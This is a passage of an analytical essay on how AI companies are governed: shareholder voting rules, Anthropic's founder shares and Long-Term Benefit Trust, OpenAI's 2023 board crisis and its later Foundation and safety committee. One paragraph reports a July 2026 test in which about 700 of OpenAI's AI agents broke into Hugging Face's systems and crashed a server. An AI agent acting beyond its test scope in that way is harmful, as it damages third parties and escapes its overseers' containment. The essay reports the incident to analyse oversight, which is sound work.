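Shareholders first have to get a proposal onto the ballot, and this became harder after 2020. Under rules the SEC adopted that year, a shareholder had to have held $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. A company could also exclude a repeated proposal for a time if its last vote was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two or 25% after three or more.

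These minimums count every vote, including the founders'. If all of SpaceX's outside shareholders supported a proposal and Musk opposed it, it would win at most 14.9% of the vote, and after a second vote the company could exclude it for having too little support. At Meta, a proposal would need the support of about 64% of outsiders to reach the 25% minimum. If every share carried one vote, support from the holders of 25% of shares would be enough.

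In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on broad social issues that were not significant to their business. Companies had previously asked the staff to confirm that they could leave a proposal out, but that November the staff announced that they would stop ruling on most of these requests for the season running to September 2026. Companies now mostly had to notify the SEC and take responsibility for their own decision. A shareholder who disagreed could sue, but few would pay for a lawsuit to win an advisory vote.

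Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, suggested a much broader limit in October 2025. He argued that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to vote on advisory proposals unless a company's own documents provide one. Federal rules let companies exclude a proposal that isn't a proper subject for shareholders under state law. If courts accepted Atkins's argument, Anthropic and other Delaware companies could therefore exclude every advisory proposal, including one asking the board to explain how it had kept the company's public-benefit promise.

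In March 2025, Delaware amended its corporate law and narrowed the records that shareholders can usually inspect, which makes it harder to gather evidence for a proposal or a lawsuit. The amendments didn't set a new ownership test for proposals. Shareholders can generally obtain formal documents such as board minutes, but emails that might show whether directors took a safety warning seriously are harder to get.

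Texas went further that year with a law that listed companies can choose to adopt. At a company that adopts it, a shareholder must have held at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months before making a proposal, and must ask the holders of at least 67% of the voting power for their support. If SpaceX, a Texas corporation, adopted this rule, a shareholder would have to ask Musk for his support, because all the other shareholders together have only 14.9% of the voting power.

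Under the Texas rule, shareholders never see a proposal unless a rich investor or a large institution is willing to sponsor it. Supporters of these limits argue that a person with $2,000 of stock shouldn't be able to make a trillion-dollar company spend money answering her personal cause. That is fair when almost no one else agrees with her. But a small shareholder can also notice a real danger, and other shareholders can always vote her proposal down.

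### Whether the founders need that much protection

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. The founders argue that investors who want quick revenue might replace them, sell the company or press it to release models too soon. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the voting structure could make an unwanted merger, a takeover offer or the removal of directors more difficult. This is an advantage for someone who fears a careless buyer.

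Anthropic can also point to revenue it has turned down. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, and, citing research and safety, chose not to develop models that generate images and video. Managers who had to please investors every quarter might have decided differently.

But Anthropic's leaders made both choices before they had any extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted in September that the new shares would be the first to give them any. The founders could reply that private investors knew the company's priorities when they invested, while anyone can buy a listed share. That worry is reasonable, but buyers of Class A shares could read about the same priorities in the prospectus.

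In Ritter's figures, technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence that founder control need not make a company a bad investment. It doesn't show that founder control caused the difference, because founders of the most sought-after companies can more easily insist on extra votes. The figures also measure returns to shareholders, not whether a company kept a public promise.

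Extra votes don't protect founders from competitors either. A founder who fears falling behind may release a model early even if no investor has asked for it. thezvi reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Sarah Kreps asked in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* whether competition, including from open Chinese models, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails.

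The main objection is that the same votes protect the founders from investors who want them to be more careful. The L.A. Times asked what shareholders could do if Anthropic's management proved unequal to the challenge, and answered "Nothing." That is slightly too strong, since shareholders can sell, and those with enough stock can sue. But it is right about general votes while the founders agree, because Founder LLC can defeat a proposal for more safety testing as easily as a demand for higher profits.

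The founders could have kept the protection they say they need with a share class that carried 50.1% of the votes only on mergers, charter changes and directors, leaving advisory proposals to Class A shareholders. The board could have ignored any advisory proposal that passed, so investors could not have used one to force out the founders or sell the company. The vote would only have embarrassed the founders, but it is one of the few ways ordinary shareholders could tell them publicly that they are breaking their promise.

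## What a board can do, and what happened at OpenAI in 2023

Unlike shareholders, directors can dismiss the chief executive or order the company not to release a model, and they don't have to wait for an annual meeting. But a board can have the legal authority to make a decision without the effective power to make it hold. A board could lawfully order its company to withhold the drug-finding model, but the order wouldn't make the public safer if the researchers who built the model moved to a rival and built it again.

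In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest legal power they had, and within five days they had to reverse the decision.

### The directors and their reason

At that time a nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI, including its for-profit arm. The directors had a duty to advance the mission, not to increase investors' profits. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

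On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The directors said in the announcement that they dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples.

Some examples came out under oath at Elon Musk's trial in 2026. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified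 that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Altman denied being dishonest, and the jury's verdict didn't settle who was right. If the directors' account is accurate, their complaint was about the second part of the four-part test. They couldn't judge whether OpenAI was keeping its promises if its chief executive didn't tell them what it was doing.

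### How the decision came apart

The directors named Murati interim chief executive and said they expected a seamless transition. They also expected Brockman to stay on as an executive, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including the director of research. By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing documents for a new company for the departing team, according to California Insider.

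Murati wanted Altman back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

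On Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft, which had had no place on the board, received a non-voting observer seat.

The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and many employees expected to sell some of their shares at about that valuation in a deal that the dismissal put in doubt. Their motives are hard to separate, because employees who wanted to save the company for its mission would have signed the same letter as those who wanted to protect their shares. According to CTech, Sutskever testified that if he had not changed sides, "the company would be destroyed". He also said his stake was worth around $7 billion by May 2026, though he has denied that he was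 worried about losing it in 2023.

Microsoft had no right to block Altman's dismissal, and Nadella testified that he had no warning of it. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Dorothy Atkins, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, 2026). He testified that he wanted to keep the team together and stop its members from joining Google or Musk (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The jury also saw texts in which he and Altman discussed new directors.

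Nadella's offer probably mattered more than any demand could have. Employees who resigned without another job lined up would have risked most of their wealth, so the directors might have doubted that they would leave. Once Microsoft was ready to hire them all, their threat to resign was credible.

The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman and let OpenAI collapse. Their duty was to the mission rather than the company, and according to Sutskever's testimony, Toner told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with it. But by then a collapse would mainly have moved the same people and research to Microsoft, which had no such mission.

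The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were more supportive of a merger than he was. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has publicly disputed this. The companies did not merge.

### What the review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry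 or letting Altman answer their concerns.

So the directors had the legal authority to do what they did. The finding that Altman's conduct didn't require his dismissal is weaker than it sounds, since very little obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and a dismissal can be wise without being mandatory. Taylor and Summers joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so some caution is warranted about a review that outsiders can't read. But the review didn't simply vindicate Altman, since Taylor told reporters it had concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop.

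The finding about safety is harder to assess. California Insider's account of the trial lists concerns about safety protocols among the directors' reasons. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's view of the internal board that reviewed new models before release. The finding and the trial account could both be true if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but doubted that Altman would tell them if one was.

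### Whether the structure or the directors failed

Many people concluded that OpenAI's structure had failed. The company had designed its board to overrule investors, but the first time the directors seriously tried to use their independence, people with money at stake reversed the decision within a week. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in an article quoted by TIME. They wrote that without outside oversight, self-regulation would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments had to play an active role.

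Others blame the directors. Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he couldn't get clear answers about their reasons. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The first interim chief executive the directors chose wanted her predecessor back, and the second wanted to see their evidence. If they had found a committed successor first and given employees specific reasons on the first day, they might have kept enough staff to survive.

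But if the directors had prepared more by sounding out Microsoft or senior staff, Altman might have heard of it and organized against them. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Because the directors kept their discussions secret, almost no one outside the board was ready to defend the decision.

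The episode may also reveal little about safety, because no one was trying to stop a dangerous release. If the directors had shown employees a test in which a new model helped an amateur make a deadly virus, many employees might have supported them. People who join an AI laboratory partly because of its mission would probably find such a test more persuasive than a vague statement about candor. This is a good reason not to conclude that a board could never stop a release. But the directors would first have needed to know about the test, and they say they learned about ChatGPT from social media.

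The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. The directors made serious mistakes, and the structure left them little room for error, because it gave them authority over the chief executive but no hold over the employees, money or computers OpenAI depended on. A more skilled board might have won, but a safeguard is not very reliable if it works only when part-time directors outmaneuver a popular chief executive.

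### The duty to monitor

OpenAI's directors tried to act on what they knew. Delaware law also requires directors to try to stay informed. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces.

A shareholder who sues under *Caremark* has to show that the directors made no real effort to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. Carelessness isn't enough, because the claim requires bad faith. The judge in the original case called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with, and courts dismiss most of these suits before trial.

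In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder got past that stage. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder had inspected the company's records, which showed no board committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. The minutes gave no sign that directors had heard about the warnings management was receiving. Blue Bell did have safety manuals and government inspections, but Delaware's Supreme Court held that these didn't show any effort by the board itself. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to monitor it.

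The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court allowed the main claim to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to add a director with safety experience.

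A court would probably consider model safety mission critical for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, so directors who never discussed it could be liable. But a board can meet the first part of the test fairly easily. If it has a safety committee that meets regularly and receives reports, a shareholder can hardly claim that the board made no effort, even if the committee asks poor questions. The shareholder would then have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored a warning, such as repeated reports that a model's safeguards didn't work.

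*Caremark* claims also rarely succeed unless the company broke the law. Hackers used software from SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks in 2020, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. The judge thought that the board's oversight had been poor, but that the directors hadn't knowingly let the company break the law or ignored clear warnings. A reckless but legal AI release would be more like the SolarWinds case than the one against Boeing, which operated under detailed aviation safety rules.

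New AI laws may make such claims easier. California now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply. Directors who knowingly let managers ignore the framework would be tolerating a breach of law, which is the traditional core of a *Caremark* claim. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can give managers wide discretion.

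A shareholder could bring a *Caremark* suit with a single share, subject to the usual conditions for a derivative suit, whereas a suit to enforce a PBC's balancing duty requires $2 million of stock. But she could sue only after the failure, and the people the model had harmed would receive nothing from the suit. The doctrine helps safety mainly by giving directors a reason to ask questions before a failure.

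### What directors need before they can act

Directors who ask questions also need a way to check the answers. In 2023 OpenAI's independent directors relied for information on executives who were in conflict with Altman. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's 52-page memo came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he hadn't spoken to several of the people the memo named and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If the directors had hired their own investigator for a month, they could have tested the accusations and shown Shear and Nadella stronger evidence.

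OpenAI later added an anonymous whistleblower hotline and several board committees. These could give directors information that executives would rather withhold, but directors would still need time to follow it up. D'Angelo was running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman, and Fidji Simo was running the grocery delivery company Instacart when she joined the board in 2024. A director with a full-time job elsewhere can read a summary of a safety test but can't easily check whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model misbehave.

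A board also needs more than one kind of expertise. OpenAI's old board included a leading AI scientist and a specialist in AI policy, but had little experience of corporate crises. The three people added in March 2024 had run or advised very large organizations, experience that would help more in a dispute with a chief executive than in judging a biology test. A board that lacks either kind of knowledge has to rely on others for it, often the managers it is supposed to supervise.

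A director who owns no shares is financially independent, but a chief executive may still be able to force her out. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever thought it close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing her. A director may reasonably owe her company some discretion, but she can't supervise its chief executive if she loses her seat for voicing criticism.

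### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, managers make the release decision before the board becomes involved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The drug-finding model would probably qualify as "High", so OpenAI could release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

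The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker. The board's Safety and Security Committee then oversees the decision, and the 2025 memorandum confirms that the committee can halt a release.

In May, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements, and called this first one the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. The company draws on recommendations from the advisory group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate", which does not guarantee that an outsider will examine any particular model.

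It makes sense to let managers decide first, because they understand the tests best and OpenAI releases models too often for directors to approve every one. But by the time the committee sees the decision on the drug-finding model, OpenAI has paid to train it, staff have prepared the launch and the chief executive has approved it. The committee would rely largely on evidence from people who work for him. To halt the release, it would have to overrule him in public or in front of his staff, and if he resisted, the directors might have to dismiss him, as their predecessors tried to do in 2023.

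Directors could avoid some of this by agreeing with the chief executive, before training begins, on which test results would block a release and which outside laboratory would run the tests. If the model then failed, the directors could withhold it under a plan the chief executive had already accepted. If the chief executive still insisted on releasing it, they could show employees and investors the agreed rule and the failed test, which is far more than the 2023 board offered them.

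## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A rule agreed before training helps only if the directors are willing to enforce it, so it matters who chooses them. OpenAI has given most of that power to the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic has given most of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each body's job is to protect its company's mission. But someone also has to choose the Foundation's directors and the Trust's trustees, and someone has to be able to object if they do the job badly.

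Both bodies hold their power through a special class of shares. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, explained the advantage in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, before OpenAI settled its new structure. A nonprofit that owned most of the ordinary shares would control the board "at least for a while", but it could lose its majority as the company issued more stock. A separate class of shares with the right to elect directors keeps that right no matter how many ordinary shares the company issues.

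### What the Foundation controls

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the operating company's directors while it holds special shares called Class N. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, create other shares that vote on directors or weaken the Class N rights. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the notice clause doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

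The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can other shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, points to a clause in the company's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation began with about 26% of the ordinary shares. If it voted all of them against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to be in favor. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If it did so entirely by issuing new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, and the share of other votes needed fell to about 86%. Because the Foundation would still choose the replacements, shareholders could harass a board that put the mission first but would struggle to take it over.

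OpenAI's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC for most business decisions, but on safety and security the charter requires them to consider only the mission. Under the memorandum, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If the board discussed whether to hold back the drug-finding model, a director couldn't lawfully argue that the delay would hurt the share price. He probably could raise the share price in a discussion about lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.

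The rule removes one reason for a release but doesn't determine whether it goes ahead. A director who wanted the revenue could still argue from the mission, saying that OpenAI needs money for safety research or that a less careful rival will reach AGI first if OpenAI slows down. He might sincerely believe these arguments, but the minutes wouldn't show whether he did.

The Foundation enforces the rule mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. The memorandum promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions under a contract between the company and the Foundation. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the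 committee's authority, so outsiders don't know exactly what counts as a safety and security action.

The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. OpenAI would therefore risk breaking an agreement with the state if it deleted the Charter's promise to help a rival close to AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise does not fully bind OpenAI because it is not in the company's legal charter.

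The restructuring ended another commitment about AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Under the new structure the Foundation has no such right, so its influence over AGI depends on the directors it appoints and the committee.

### The same people on two boards

In October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting the mission, those nine would be judging a board they belonged to. Altman is one of the nine, so he can vote on which directors supervise him.

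The nine directors who sit on both boards have a duty to the mission when they meet as the Foundation's board, and a duty to balance it with shareholders' interests when they meet as the company's board. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer on how the duties differ. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

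Two directors sit only on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee and can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

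California and Delaware had both required a second Foundation-only director by late October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board. Christiano's appointment clearly meets that condition. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant a director in office in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. OpenAI's critics have accepted that Christiano's appointment meets the requirement, so the stricter reading may never be tested.

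OpenAI also made Altman harder to dismiss. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), the October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss a chief executive. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This reading comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Musk. With eight non-employee directors, six would have to vote against Altman. The rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted for it.

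Those eight directors may have other reasons to hesitate. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that five of them have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a large OpenAI customer, and so are Nubank and BNY, the banks that David Vélez and Robin Vince run. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund.

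Personal stakes in suppliers are more troubling than ties to customers, because the value of a stake can depend directly on how fast OpenAI grows, whereas a bank that buys OpenAI's models for its staff could probably wait a few months for the next one. According to the OpenAI Report Card, which critics of the company published a year after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in it.

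### What the safety committee has done

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the structure keeps "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026 is the best evidence of how active the committee has been. He said it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said no one had pushed back.

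This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. It also counts somewhat against Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, which said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. But OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish a report would be weak evidence that the committee could hold back OpenAI's most valuable product for six months.

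Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review examined each of the memorandum's terms. Its authors were Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. The table draws on their findings and adds Christiano's appointment, which came too late for them to include.

| Commitment | What was publicly known by autumn 2026 |
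|---|---|
| The safety committee can halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | No known staff for overseeing the company |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano since September 2026 |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only manager, but most directors have business ties |
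| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | No report by September |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training | No public confirmation |

The lack of staff is probably the most serious of these gaps, because the committee consists of part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees. The Foundation could fix this without the company's agreement, because under the memorandum its board decides any disagreement between the two about what the Foundation reasonably needs. So either the Foundation hasn't insisted on staff for the committee, or it has hired them without saying so. Taylor, the Foundation's chairman, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which suggests he doesn't see supervising the company as a large part of the Foundation's work.

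An accident in July 2026 showed why the committee might need its own staff. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models when about 700 of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

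No one outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warnings in June. Its best-known power, halting releases, would not have helped, because the danger came from a test. The committee also oversees model development, so it could presumably have demanded stronger containment, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

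Not For Private Gain concluded from this and similar incidents that OpenAI was "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule governs what directors consider. Staff can make a bad decision without any director thinking about money. Showing a breach would require the board's papers or a director willing to describe the discussion.

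The OpenAI Report Card judged that the Foundation had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". This seems fair on board overlap. The report card is less careful about safety. It says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since" the restructuring, but its own details spread those closures over about two years. It also treats Christiano's appointment as a public-relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing fits that reading, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to object to a release.

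### How Anthropic's trust works

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as a couple's children, who can complain if the trustees mismanage the money. Delaware also allows purpose trusts like Anthropic's, whose trustees serve a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how Anthropic's works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were the outside lawyers who helped design it, so they know its terms well but aren't neutral judges of it.

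The trust has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This standard is looser than the one for OpenAI's safety committee, which may consider only the mission. Part of an Anthropic trustee's job is to consider investors' interests, including what a delay would cost them.

The trust elects directors through its Class T share. When Anthropic created that class in 2023, the trust could elect one of five directors, and the proportion it could elect grew as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic argued at the time that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

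Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they can remove a colleague by not re-electing her. The trustees later elected Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court. In Anthropic's announcement, the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, cited Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs.

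Trustees have a broad right to ask Anthropic for information and resources. The company can refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. A merger would presumably count, but an ordinary model release might not.

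In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. And a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, a route Anthropic calls a "failsafe". The required supermajority rises over time, but neither the company nor its lawyers said in 2023 how high it would go.

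The failsafe protects Anthropic from trustees who become incompetent or use their power for something other than the mission. But shareholders could, in principle, also use it to remove a trust that was doing its job. They would almost certainly need the founders' support, because the founders hold so much of the voting power. The trust's survival may therefore depend on the founders, who are the people it most needs to supervise.

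### Four directors or three

Press accounts disagree about how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust controls. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four. An Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, which quotes the prospectus, gives the most detailed breakdown and explains the disagreement.

| Directors | Who chooses them | Whether anyone else must agree |
|---|---|---|
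| Three | The trust | No |
| One | The trust | Yes, the board's nominating committee |
| Three | Other shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders' company | No |

The trust therefore fills four seats, a majority, but it needs someone else's consent to fill one of them. It also needs the committee's consent to remove that director, and the founders will probably control the committee. Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

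Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's committee limits the trust's power over the board, but Anthropic is exempt from the requirement because that power makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee.

The founders can't choose the fourth trust director alone either, because only the trust can nominate one. A director both sides accept may well be more independent than one either side could choose alone. But if they can't agree and the seat stays empty, the board could split three to three. A tie would normally defeat a motion to block a release or dismiss Dario Amodei.

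The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In May 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). The trust later appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

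Narasimhan's experience is relevant to the mission because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. But Anthropic's managers publicly welcomed both appointments, so neither tested whether the trust would act against their wishes. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or appointing one whom the founders opposed.

### A release that safety staff oppose

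Suppose managers want to release the drug-finding model next week. The safety staff object because they have found a way to bypass its safeguards and get instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily.

At OpenAI, the objection would go to the Safety Advisory Group, but Altman or someone he designates could approve the release against its advice. The safety committee would then have to learn of the objection. Kolter receives whatever safety information the company gives its own board, so if managers left the failed safeguard out of their summary for directors, he could get the same incomplete summary. The safety staff could still reach directors through the whistleblower hotline, and a committee with its own staff could look at the tests directly.

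Once the committee knew, it could stop the release within a day. It wouldn't have to dismiss anyone or show that the model had crossed a risk threshold. It would have to ignore the lost revenue, and neither the company's board nor its shareholders could lawfully overrule it. This power is much better than the one the directors had in 2023, because stopping one release is far less likely to provoke a staff revolt than dismissing a popular chief executive.

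The Foundation's board could overrule the committee, though. It could reduce the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general, or change the committee's members, which the memorandum doesn't list as requiring notice. The chair can't sit on the company's board, so to replace Kolter the directors would have to appoint Christiano or recruit another outsider. Kolter could also lose a vote inside the committee. Only two of the Foundation's directors don't sit on the company's board, so a committee of five would have at least three members who serve on both boards.

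At Anthropic, the safety staff might reach the board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Four of the seven directors could order a halt to the release as quickly as OpenAI's committee could. But they would have to know about the release first, and the prospectus doesn't seem to require managers to bring such a decision to the board. The directors would also be free to weigh the lost revenue.

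The trustees could ask for the test results, but someone would first have to tell them about the dispute. They couldn't block the release themselves. They also couldn't dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because they act only by electing and removing directors. If the directors sided with management, the trustees could replace three of them and hope the new ones won over a fourth. That might take days if the trustees had candidates ready, and probably weeks or months if they didn't.

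| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body that could stop the release | The safety committee | A majority of the board |
| What it may consider | The mission only | The mission, shareholders and the people affected |
| Likely speed once it knows | A day or so | A day or so if four directors agree, much longer if the trust has to replace directors |
| Who could overrule it | The Foundation's board, where nine of eleven directors also serve on the company's board | The founders and the trust, by changing directors |

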